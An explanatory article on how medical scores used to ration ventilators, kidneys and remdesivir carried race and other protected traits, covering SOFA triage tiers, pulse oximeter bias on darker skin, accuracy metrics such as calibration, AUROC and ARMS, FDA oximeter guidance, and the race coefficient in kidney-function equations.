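# How Medical Scores for Rationing Scarce Treatment Carried Race and Other Protected Traits, and What This Means for AI

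## How a score decides who gets a scarce treatment

Rationing in medicine means choosing who receives a treatment when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. Hospitals and transplant systems often ration by score. Staff collect facts about each patient, such as blood tests, vital signs and age. A formula turns those facts into a number, which determines the patient's place in the queue or whether the patient may join it. A machine-learning model that predicts risk from medical records also produces this kind of score, but a computer fitted its formula to past data instead of a committee writing it.

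Several scores that looked purely clinical turned out to treat equally ill people differently by a *protected trait*, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that law or ethics restricts as a reason for treating people differently. Race has had the most scrutiny. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Since 2019, medical societies have removed race from their equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two other societies kept race in their calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures because they judged that the accuracy lost by removing it would be unfair to underserved patients.

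### Ventilators, kidneys and a drug

US states and hospitals plan for disasters with *crisis standards of care*, rules for rationing intensive care when an emergency exceeds capacity. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes how, under these rules, an overwhelmed hospital stops serving patients in order of arrival and gives its beds and ventilators to those most likely to survive. The usual measure is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which assigns up to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total between 0 (best) and 24. Plans divide this scale into priority tiers at different scores. A patient who scores 8 is in the top tier of a plan from Maryland but the second tier of plans from Pennsylvania and New York. A patient who scores 12 is in the third of four tiers in Maryland but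 the bottom tier in Pennsylvania and New York. When Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied two guidelines to the same past admissions in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, one gave lowest priority to 4.3% of them and the other to 8.9%, and the two selected substantially different patients.

Massachusetts combined SOFA with a judgement about longer-term survival. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals scored in the spring of 2020. Each patient got 1 to 4 points for SOFA, plus 2 points if death was likely within five years or 4 if it was likely within one. For the first two weeks, the extra points depended on other serious illnesses instead, but the state changed this after advocates objected that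 it would count against minorities and disabled people. Totals of 1 or 2 meant highest priority, 3 to 5 intermediate, and 6 to 8 lowest. A patient with a SOFA score of 8 and perhaps four years to live would have got 2 points for each, 4 in total, and waited behind patients in the highest-priority group.

The hospitals found enough ventilators and never used the scores, but Riviello and colleagues simulated a shortage, and the result shows why planners use scores. If the hospitals had been 30 ventilators short for their 244 patients, rationing by score would have killed an estimated 8 people who in fact survived, while a lottery would have killed 23. With a shortage of 140, the gap narrowed to 76 deaths by score and 88 by lottery, a difference that could be due to chance.

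Kidneys from deceased donors are always scarce. In the United States, 143,982 adult candidates were on the waiting list in 2024, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Surgeons performed 27,660 adult kidney transplants that year, including those from living donors, while 3,743 candidates died waiting and 4,901 left the list because they had become too sick. Priority for a deceased donor's kidney depends mainly on how long the candidate's own kidneys have been failing. That time is counted from when the patient goes on dialysis, or earlier, from when the kidneys' filtering rate drops to 20 mL per minute. Clinics seldom measure that rate directly. They estimate it with a score, the *estimated glomerular filtration rate* (eGFR), which they calculate from creatinine, a muscle waste product in the blood, and other data such as age and sex.

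Access to a scarce drug often depends on a single threshold. In May 2020 the US drug regulator, the FDA, authorised the antiviral remdesivir for COVID-19 patients with severe disease, which it defined as an SpO2 of 94% or less on room air, or a need for extra oxygen or machine support. SpO2 is blood oxygen saturation as estimated by a fingertip pulse oximeter; SaO2 is the same quantity measured in arterial blood. The federal government controlled distribution, and the California Department of Public Health's *Remdesivir Distribution Fact Sheet* warned hospitals that supply was limited and advised them to have a team separate from the treating clinicians decide who got the drug.

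### Like cases and relevant differences

All of these schemes treat patients unequally on purpose. The classic test of whether this is fair is whether like cases are treated alike, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces to Aristotle. Hardly anyone disputes the principle, but it cannot settle a case on its own, because any two patients are alike in some respects and unlike in others. In *Politics*, Aristotle asked, "equality or inequality of what?" He argued that the best flutes should go to the best players rather than the better born. Only skill matters, because flutes are for playing and good birth does not improve anyone's playing.

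Hospital triage has no agreed purpose. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* explains that protocols may aim at short-term or long-term survival. They may also aim at "fair innings", which considers the stages of life a person has yet to experience. First come, first served has few defenders, because it favours people who can easily reach a hospital. Sources also disagree about the status of saving the most life-years. Riviello and colleagues describe it as one of the two main aims of the early frameworks, whereas *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* describes it as a widely rejected alternative to saving as many lives as possible.

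Suppose two patients, aged 35 and 75, both have a SOFA score of 7, and the older one arrived an hour earlier. If the aim is to save the most lives, these facts give neither patient priority, and the choice might as well be random. If the aim is to save the most life-years, the younger patient goes first, and if it is to treat patients in order of arrival, the older one does. A *relevant difference* is a difference between two patients that justifies giving one of them priority, given the stated aim of the allocation.

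The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that the principle of treating like cases alike is superfluous, because outside values must first determine who counts as alike, and those values then settle how people should be treated. He thought that talk of equality mostly causes confusion. He is right that a hospital cannot use the principle to decide whether age should count. But the principle may still be useful when combined with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presumption of equality, which holds that people should get equal shares unless whoever wants unequal shares can justify them. Under this presumption, whoever puts a variable into a score's formula must explain how it serves the aim.

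Aristotle also wrote that birth would matter in deciding who gets a flute if it contributed to excellence in flute-playing. He could dismiss that possibility, but designers of medical scores often can't, because age does predict survival, and race correlates with many outcomes for reasons that include poverty, pollution and poor access to care. So a variable's ability to predict an outcome cannot be enough to make it relevant to who gets treated.

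### Six links from aim to allocation

Using a score to allocate a scarce treatment involves six linked parts. The *aim* is what the allocation is meant to achieve. The *target* is the recorded outcome that the score predicts as a stand-in for the aim, or, in the simplest schemes, the patient's current physical state, which the score estimates. The *measured inputs* are the facts that staff collect, and the *formula* combines them. The *cut-off* is the value at which a patient gains or loses eligibility or priority, and the *allocation* is what then happens to the ventilator, organ or drug.

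| Link | Ventilators, Massachusetts 2020 | Deceased-donor kidneys | Remdesivir, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Save lives and life-years | Put the longest-failing kidneys first | Reserve the drug for severe disease |
| Target | Death in hospital, or within one or five years | True filtering rate | Low blood oxygen |
| Measured inputs | Organ function; a doctor's estimate of life expectancy | Creatinine, age, sex | SpO2 |
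| Formula | Sum of points | eGFR equation | None; the reading stands |
| Cut-off | 2 and 5 points | 20 mL per minute | 94% |
| Allocation | Lowest totals first | Waiting time starts | Patient may receive the drug |

Each link can fail while the others hold. The best-documented faults sit at these places:

- Pulse oximeters that read too high in patients with darker skin fail at the measured input.
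- The race coefficient, a multiplier that older eGFR equations applied to patients recorded as Black, fails at the formula.
- SOFA also fails at the formula, because the same total can stand for different risks of death in Black and White patients.
- Software that picked patients for extra care by their predicted spending fails at the target, since spending is not the same as illness.

An error at any earlier step matters most near the cut-off. A patient whose eGFR is 21 instead of 20 feels no different, but does not start accruing waiting time. OPTN (2025), the network that runs organ allocation in the United States, requires every kidney programme to look for Black candidates whom a race-inclusive formula wrongly left above the cut-off.

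### The same score and different risks

Calibration is one of two statistics that describe how well a score predicts, and the two can disagree. It measures how closely predicted risk matches observed outcomes. In an example from *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), of the patients to whom a model gives a 10% risk, 10 in 100 should have the event. Checking calibration for all patients together may give a different answer from checking it within each group.

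Suppose 200 patients have the same score, which the formula translates into a 10% risk of death. Half belong to group A and half to group B. Five patients in A die, and 15 in B. The total of 20 deaths matches the prediction, so checking all the patients together reveals no error. But the predicted risk is twice the actual death rate in A and a third below the rate in B. If the hospital gives ventilators only to patients with a predicted risk below 8%, it turns both groups away, although patients in A, whose risk is 5%, should have qualified. With a limit of 12%, it accepts both groups, including patients in B, whose 15% risk should have excluded them. Real gaps are usually smaller. In the top tier of the Pennsylvania plan, Miller and colleagues found that 2.7% of Black patients' stays and 3.8% of White patients' stays ended in death.

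*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* defines it as an estimate of the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Only the order of the patients matters, so doubling every predicted risk in group A would not change the AUROC within that group.

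This has practical consequences even apart from group differences. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart disease risk with almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 for a well-calibrated model and 0.776 for one that overestimated risk. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have slightly preferred the second. At the customary 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selected 206.

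### Open use, correlation and mismeasurement

Critics often say that a score "uses race" or contains "a proxy for race", but they use these phrases for very different situations. A *proxy* is a variable used in place of something else; in this field, it is usually an input that carries information about a protected trait. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates two claims that people make with the word. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about capacity, meaning that one could guess race from zip code. The claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race describes what the model does. Capacity comes in degrees and is so common that an auditor could accuse a great many features on that basis. Some legal scholars therefore use a stricter definition. For Prince and Schwarcz, whose view *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) sets out, proxy discrimination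 requires that the feature predict the outcome because of its link with the trait, so a coincidental correlation does not qualify.

The use of a trait is easiest to spot when it is open, because the trait appears in the formula. The race coefficient was an example, and so is any triage rule that counts age. A trait used this way is often itself a proxy for something nobody has measured, as age is for the years a person has left.

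An input can also correlate with a trait while measuring illness correctly, as may have happened with the Massachusetts scores. Riviello and colleagues found 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients, although the AUROC was about the same for Black patients (0.76) and White patients (0.78). They attribute the gap to Black patients being sicker on arrival; 72% had COVID-19, compared with 32% of White patients. If they are right, the inputs measured illness correctly, and the dispute is about whether a hospital should put the healthiest first when past injustice has affected who is healthy. However, the evidence that the score was equally accurate for both groups is thin. Only 21 Black patients died, and the study used a calibration test that Van Calster and colleagues advise against, partly because it so easily misses real errors.

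Mismeasurement is a different problem, in which equally ill people from different groups get different readings, as when an oximeter overstates one patient's oxygen and not the other's. Deleting race from the formula doesn't fix this, since race was never in it. A better oximeter also would not have changed the Massachusetts result if the patients really were sicker. Telling these situations apart requires checking whether the trait is in the formula and whether equally ill people get the same reading regardless of group. A single score can have both problems.

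All of this can happen without anyone intending harm. Tschantz notes that some definitions of proxy discrimination require intention, while others require only a statistical association or a causal effect. Good intentions don't prevent the problem either. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount that the 1978 US cotton dust standard required employers to scale lung function results by race, so that lower average readings would not keep Black applicants from getting jobs. In a clinic, the same kind of adjustment can make a sick Black patient's lungs look normal and delay the diagnosis.

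## Oxygen readings that vary with skin tone

Errors in most medical inputs are hard to prove because nobody knows the patient's true value, but a laboratory machine can measure blood oxygen saturation directly in a sample of arterial blood. Researchers can therefore compare the fingertip reading (SpO2) with the arterial one (SaO2) from the same moment and check whether patients with the same SaO2 get the same SpO2. Most large comparisons suggest that patients with darker skin tend to get higher fingertip readings, by roughly one percentage point. Even this small error matters because hospitals use cutoffs in the reading to make decisions, such as the 94% limit for remdesivir. The reading can also be used in SOFA-2 (the revised version of SOFA) and appear in the records developers use to train AI models.

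### From two wavelengths to one percentage

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through it. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs much more red light and somewhat less infrared when it has no oxygen attached. The ratio of red to infrared light absorbed therefore depends on how much of the haemoglobin is carrying oxygen.

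Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too, and the device uses the pulse to remove their effect. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, and absorption briefly rises. At each wavelength the device divides this pulsing part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared result, which leaves a single ratio, R. To learn which R goes with which saturation, manufacturers have volunteers breathe air with little oxygen and take arterial samples as their saturation falls. A common textbook approximation of the resulting curve is

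SpO2 = 110 − 25R

so an R of 0.5 gives a reading of 97.5%, and an R of 1 gives 85%.

*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes an experiment on live pigs in which pigment affected the readings, although in principle it should cancel out because melanin belongs to the steady part of the signal. Pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in saturation, so the oximeter's output changed less than it should have. Suppose, for illustration, that pigment shrinks every change in R by a tenth, starting from a correct reading of 97.5%. When the true saturation falls to 92.5%, the oximeter shows 93%, and when it falls to 85%, the oximeter shows 86.25%. The error grows as the patient gets sicker, which clinical studies have also found.

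This is probably not the whole mechanism. Researchers still disagree about how skin interacts with oximeters and why pigment seems to affect only some models, according to a 2025 critique of US policy by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, several of whom test oximeters at the University of California, San Francisco. The critique is reprinted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

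### What hospital records showed

Reports that oximeters perform poorly on dark skin first appeared nearly 40 years ago. Current concern dates from December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which most clinicians would find acceptable, with arterial samples. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% of cases for White patients. Dangerously low SaO2 with a normal-looking SpO2 is called *occult hypoxemia*. Carolyn Hendrickson, who later led her own study, told Healio (2025) that the letter prompted more research in two years than the previous two decades had.

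Later studies found a smaller but fairly consistent gap. *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Parr and colleagues of 15 studies and 207,464 patients. Black patients were 67% more likely than White patients to have occult hypoxemia (95% confidence interval 47% to 90%). The absolute difference was 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points.

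Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, used records from 186 US hospitals to examine whether misleading readings changed what happened to patients. The study included 24,504 COVID-19 patients with an SpO2 reading within ten minutes of an arterial sample. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and several laboratory results, SpO2 overstated SaO2 by 0.93 points more in Black patients and 0.49 points more in Hispanic patients than in White patients. Occult hypoxemia occurred at least once in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients.

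These hospitals gave remdesivir and the steroid dexamethasone to patients whose saturation was below 94%. Fawzy and colleagues studied 8,635 patients who had seemed well enough on admission not to need the drugs. They counted a patient as having an unrecognised need for treatment if the first SaO2 was below 94% while SpO2 was 94% or higher. The odds of an unrecognised need were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.72), and 1.18 times as high for Hispanic patients.

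Patients with an unrecognised need got their first dose after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for patients whose need the oximeter had caught. Both groups included patients of every race, so the 48-minute difference is the delay associated with a misleading reading, not a gap between Black and White patients. Fawzy and colleagues found no significant evidence that this delay differed by race. Race also made no significant difference to waiting time once they accounted for unrecognised need. If that is right, Black patients lost time because they got misleading readings more often, not because each misleading reading delayed them more than it delayed other patients.

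The evidence of harm beyond the delay is mixed. Patients with an unrecognised need had 2.41 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but Fawzy and colleagues could not tell whether late treatment was the reason. They found no significant effect on deaths or length of stay, and both estimates were lower for these patients: their odds of death were 0.84 times as high (0.71 to 1.01), and their stays were 1.4 days shorter.

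All of these results could be biased in either direction because they include only patients whose true saturation was eventually measured with an arterial sample. Patients who had reassuring oximeter readings and never had a sample are missing from the data, and they might have done worse because nobody would have caught a false reading. But doctors may also order a sample because they distrust the oximeter, in which case errors would be more common in the records than in ordinary practice.

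### Race as a stand-in for skin tone

All of these studies sorted patients by race, because hospitals record race and almost never measure skin tone. But race is a poor proxy for skin tone. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out that skin tones vary widely within the Black and Asian Indian communities. A study that puts light and dark skin in the same category will tend to understate any effect of pigment on the readings.

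Differences in circulation might also explain part of a racial gap in readings. Poor circulation in the fingers weakens the pulse signal and is more likely in people with diabetes or vascular disease. In the group whose treatment Fawzy and colleagues followed, 59.5% of Black patients had diabetes, compared with 49.2% of White patients. Hendrickson told Healio that her own study tested whether skin pigment causes the bias, which is a different hypothesis from one about race.

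More than 43% of the patients whose need for treatment went unrecognised were White, so thinking of the fault as one that affects Black patients also overlooks many of the others it affects.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, avoided the proxy by measuring skin directly. Their study, known as EXAKT, used a handheld spectrophotometer, which records the colour of light that skin reflects. From the lightness (L\*) and yellowness (b\*) of the back of the hand they calculated the *individual typology angle*:

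ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*)

expressed in degrees. An angle above 55° counts as very light, and one below −30° as dark. The method isn't perfect, since the angle depends on where on the body one measures it, but it does not depend on an observer's judgement.

EXAKT tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had sent to COVID-19 patients to use at home. The researchers recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024, and deliberately over-represented patients with darker skin. Intensive care was an unusual setting for testing home devices, but it was practical because these patients already had a tube in an artery. Staff could put two study oximeters on a hand, note the readings and draw blood at once. They collected 11,018 pairs of readings.

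At the same SaO2, all five devices read higher on a patient with typical dark skin (an angle of −44°) than on one with typical light skin (46°), by 0.6 to 1.5 points depending on the device. All five also overstated low saturations and understated high ones, so the higher readings on darker skin added to the error in patients who were short of oxygen and sometimes reduced it in patients who were not.

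Patients at home were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or less. Martin and colleagues calculated how often a patient whose SaO2 was 92% or lower would get a reading above 94%, and so would not be prompted to seek help. The rate of such misses was 1.2% to 26.9% with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% with dark skin, depending on the device. Within each device, misses were 2.3 to 7.1 times as frequent with dark skin, and false alarms were less frequent.

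The choice of device mattered as much as skin tone. The best device missed 7.6% of cases in dark-skinned patients, while the worst missed 26.9% in light-skinned patients. The worst device also missed 62.2% of cases in dark-skinned patients, but its ratio of dark-skin to light-skin miss rates was the smallest, 2.3, because it missed so many cases in both groups.

Martin and colleagues did not test the larger oximeters that hospitals use, and they warn that poor circulation in very ill patients may have exaggerated the effect of pigment. Only 16% of their arterial measurements were at or below 92%. Their estimates of occult hypoxemia were imprecise but tended to rise with darker skin.

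### How a cut-off magnifies a small error

A difference of 1.5 points or less can multiply missed cases several times over because of the cut-off. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to anyone whose reading is 92% or less, and a patient's true saturation is 91%, so the patient should qualify. Suppose also that readings are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points.

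Without any bias, the readings centre on 91. The cut-off is 1 point, or half a standard deviation, above that. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than half a standard deviation about 31% of the time, so this is how often the patient misses out on the drug by chance. A bias of 1.5 points moves the centre to 92.5. The cut-off is then a quarter of a standard deviation below the centre, and the chance of a reading above it is 60%. The bias nearly doubles the patient's chance of missing out on the drug, although no single reading would look suspicious.

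The bias also affects patients who should not qualify, such as one whose true saturation is 93%. Without the bias, this patient has a 31% chance of a reading of 92% or less, and so of receiving the drug anyway. With the bias, that chance falls to 11%. Fewer false alarms spare patients unnecessary treatment when the drug is plentiful, but when it is scarce, a false alarm gives someone a dose that another patient needed. Patients with lighter skin then have an advantage whether or not they qualify, because they are more likely to get the drug in both cases.

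The bias hardly matters for patients whose oxygen is far from the cut-off. If the true saturation is 85%, the chance of a reading above 92% is 0.02% without the bias and 0.3% with it, and clinicians would notice such a patient in either case. The bias harms patients whose oxygen is slightly too low, and their treatment often depends on a single number.

A more precise oximeter makes a cut-off fairer only if someone also removes the bias. If the random error is halved to 1 point and the bias stays the same, the chance of a miss falls from 31% to 16% for the patient whose readings are unbiased, but rises from 60% to 69% for the other patient. It rises because random error sometimes pushed the second patient's reading back under the limit, and smaller errors do this less often.

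Some cut-offs apply to a change in saturation instead of its level. Sleep clinics often count a partial blockage of breathing only if oxygen drops by 3 or 4 points. A constant bias would not affect the size of this drop, because it would raise the readings before and after equally. But *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a Mass General Brigham study in which oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow in Black participants than in white participants. This fits the pig experiment, in which pigment shrank the response to a change. It does not prove that pigment is the cause, because the study again compares people by race, and oxygen may really fall less in some people for other reasons.

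### An average that was too low

EquiOx, a study from San Francisco, at first seems to contradict these findings. Hendrickson's team enrolled 631 intensive care patients between 2022 and 2024 and collected 1,760 pairs of readings, with research staff at the bedside. As in EXAKT, they measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment*, reports that the median reading was 1.7 points below the true saturation, and was too low in light, medium and dark skin alike.

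But readings fell less far below the true saturation in patients with dark skin, by 0.5 points after adjustment, which matches the direction in EXAKT. The proportion of readings that were too high, 20% overall, was also larger among these patients, and Hendrickson calls this error "the worrisome direction" in ACC's *EquiOx*. An error that is smaller on average can still be more dangerous. If an oximeter reads on average 1.7 points low on light skin and 1.2 points low on dark skin, the earlier patient with a true saturation of 91% has a 9% chance of a reading above 92% with light skin and a 14% chance with dark skin.

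EquiOx leaves the size of the effect uncertain, because only 14% of its patients had dark skin. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three devices and did not detect a skin-tone bias, though it could not rule out a small one. Low saturation and old age had much stronger links with error. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier studies of about 400 patients each. One found a larger bias in darker skin and the other found no effect, but both judged skin colour by eye. When random error is several points wide, a small study can easily miss a bias of one point. EXAKT's designers calculated that they needed about 900 patients and 10,800 pairs to detect a difference of 1.5 points reliably. The null results are therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size, but they are stronger evidence that pigment is only one of several sources of error in these devices.

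### Why the standard accuracy measure missed it

Manufacturers and regulators judge oximeters mainly by *accuracy root mean square*, or ARMS. To calculate it, a tester subtracts SaO2 from SpO2 for every pair, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. For a group of readings with a constant bias,

ARMS² = bias² + (standard deviation)²

Because of the squaring, a small bias adds little to the result when the random error is large. Squaring also removes the sign, so a reading 2 points too high counts the same as one 2 points too low, although only the first hides a lack of oxygen. The table applies the formula to the patient whose true saturation is 91%, using a cut-off of 92% and a random error of 2 points.

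| Bias | Average reading | Chance of a missed case | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 31% | 2.0 |
| 0.6 too high | 91.6 | 42% | 2.1 |
| 1.5 too high | 92.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 1.2 too low | 89.8 | 14% | 2.3 |
| 1.7 too low | 89.3 | 9% | 2.6 |

Every row has an ARMS within a limit of 3, and the row with the fewest missed cases has the worst ARMS. EXAKT found a similar mismatch in real devices, where ARMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones while the rate of missed cases rose steeply with darker skin.

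Pooling results across skin tones hides even more of the bias. Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a manufacturer could test an oximeter on ten healthy adults, only two of whom needed to have "darkly pigmented" skin, a phrase the guidance left to the tester's judgement. If the device reads 1.5 points too high on those two and has no bias on the other eight, its overall ARMS is 2.1. The international standard is even looser, since it also asks for only ten people but has no requirement about skin tone.

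Laboratory tests can also make oximeters look more accurate than they are in practice. The volunteers are healthy, and Lipnick and colleagues describe a widespread practice of warming their hands to improve circulation, which may mask differences between skin colours. In EquiOx, which studied patients, ARMS was 3.9. Even in the laboratory, 13 of 33 products that the San Francisco group had tested failed the 2013 standard, according to Abrams, who found little relation between price and accuracy. Manufacturers still advertise ARMS. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a new sensor with an ARMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". That is a good score, but ARMS does not measure how often the sensor would miss low oxygen in a patient with dark skin.

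### The FDA's unfinished guidance

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a stricter test in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends at least 150 healthy participants and 3,000 pairs of readings. Testers would sort participants by eye into three groups on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colours, with at least a quarter of participants in each group. They would also measure each participant's individual typology angle. ARMS would have to be below 3% with statistical confidence, so a device could no longer pass just because its estimated error fell below the limit by chance.

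The main addition is a limit on how much the average error can differ between skin tones. For saturations above 85%, the difference must be less than 1.5 points between any two Monk groups, or across a 100-degree range of the typology angle. From 70% to 85%, the limit is 3.5 points.

Martin and colleagues argue that a 1.5-point limit is too loose, because it is about the largest difference they found in any of the five home devices, and those devices missed far more cases in people with dark skin. In the worked example, a bias just inside the limit could still raise the chance of a missed case from 31% to almost 60%. Lipnick and colleagues add that the limits are based on preliminary data from only one or two oximeters.

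They also worry that the test is too expensive. Few laboratories can run a study with 150 participants, so manufacturers might leave the market or raise prices, and patients in poorer countries might lose access to oximeters. They would let the number of participants vary with how a device performs. They also want a stricter definition of dark skin. Testers would measure every participant's typology angle, but the draft requires an angle of −50° or below from only half of the darkest group, so a study could pass with 12.5% of its participants meeting that threshold.

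Abrams, who wrote for the advocacy group Public Citizen, wants the FDA to act on oximeters already in use. As of March 2025, the agency had not recalled any for poor accuracy, and it has proposed a less demanding approach for existing devices. Undark (2025) reports that the FDA expects some of them to meet the new criteria without much modification and plans to publish a list of those that pass. Abrams also thinks labels should state the measured difference in performance between very light and very dark skin, whereas the FDA's draft would let a manufacturer say that its device performs "comparably" across skin tones.

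By December 2026 the FDA had not announced a final version. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the document only as "under construction", below both priority lists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the document has since moved up to the second tier for fiscal 2027, which covers documents the agency will publish if resources permit.

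Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, and the 2013 guidance was voluntary too. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers searched for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour in the FDA's public summaries of the oximeters it had cleared. At least one term appeared in 4.1% of summaries from before the 2013 guidance and in 25% of those since 2016.

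## A race term inside the kidney function equations

Kidney function equations differed by race because their designers put race in the formula, whereas pulse oximeters gave different readings by skin tone without anyone entering a patient's race. For about two decades, US laboratories measured creatinine the same way in everyone, but many then multiplied the estimate of kidney function by as much as 1.21 for patients recorded as Black. A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier, so it could delay the start of waiting time for a transplant. The transplant network banned these equations in July 2022 and has since been restoring the waiting time that Black candidates lost. But designers added the multiplier because of a real pattern in the data, and the equation that replaced it also has errors that differ by race.

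### From creatinine to a filtration rate

The filtration rate is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of waste each minute. Poff (2022) gives the usual scale in *Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations*. An adult under 60 normally has an eGFR above 90 mL per minute. A value below 60 for more than three months indicates moderate to severe chronic kidney disease. Patients below 15 are in the last stage and eventually need regular dialysis or a transplant.

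A clinic can measure the rate directly by injecting a tracer that the kidneys remove and timing its disappearance, but this takes hours. Creatinine offers a shortcut. Muscles release it at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys filter it out, so its level in the blood settles where removal matches production. Roughly,

filtration rate ≈ creatinine production / creatinine level in the blood

If the level of creatinine in the blood doubles while production stays the same, filtration has about halved. A blood test measures the level but not production, which varies with muscle and diet, so the equations estimate production from facts a clinic already has. Age and sex help because older people and women tend to have less muscle, and the equations used race for the same purpose.

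Researchers fit these equations to people whose filtration they have measured directly. The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study produced the first widely used one in 1999. Its popular short version multiplied the result by 1.210 for Black patients. (The longer original used 1.180, which is probably why many accounts put the increase at 16% to 18%.) In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, or CKD-EPI, pooled several studies to build a more accurate equation:

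eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. "Min" means the smaller of the two numbers in its brackets and "max" the larger, so only one of the two power terms affects each patient's result. The result is in mL per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres.

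The same collaboration published a version without race in 2021:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The researchers deleted the last factor and refitted the curve to Black and non-Black participants together, which changed most of the other numbers too. The new curve lies between the two old ones.

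### One patient at the cut-off

Waiting time starts when a patient's eGFR falls to 20 or when dialysis begins, whichever comes first. But for adults, an eGFR counts only from the day the patient registers with a transplant hospital, according to Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*. Dialysis counts from its first day, even if the patient registers later. Because the limit of 20 is above 15, where the last stage of kidney disease begins, patients can build up waiting time before they need dialysis, and some get a kidney early enough to avoid it. A much higher limit would give waiting time to people whose own kidneys might last for years.

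Take a 50-year-old Black man whose creatinine is 3.7. Dividing by 0.9 gives 4.11, which is more than 1, so the "min" term equals 1 and drops out. Without the race coefficient, the 2009 equation gives

141 × 4.11^(−1.209) × 0.993^50 = 18.0

and multiplying by 1.159 raises this to 20.8. The table compares the equations for a man of his age.

| Equation | eGFR at creatinine 3.7 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
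|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient recorded as Black | 20.8 | 3.83 |
| 2009, any other patient | 18.0 | 3.39 |
| 2021, everyone | 19.1 | 3.56 |

How much waiting time he loses depends on how fast his kidneys are failing. Suppose he and a White man with identical test results have already registered, and the estimate without the coefficient falls by 3 points a year. The White man's estimate reached 20 about eight months ago. The Black man's will reach 20 in about three months, when his estimate without the coefficient is 17.3. He starts gaining waiting time 11 months later and never catches up, because both men then gain it at the same rate. If their kidneys fail half as fast, the gap is 22 months. Under the 2021 equation, both men would have started gaining waiting time three or four months ago.

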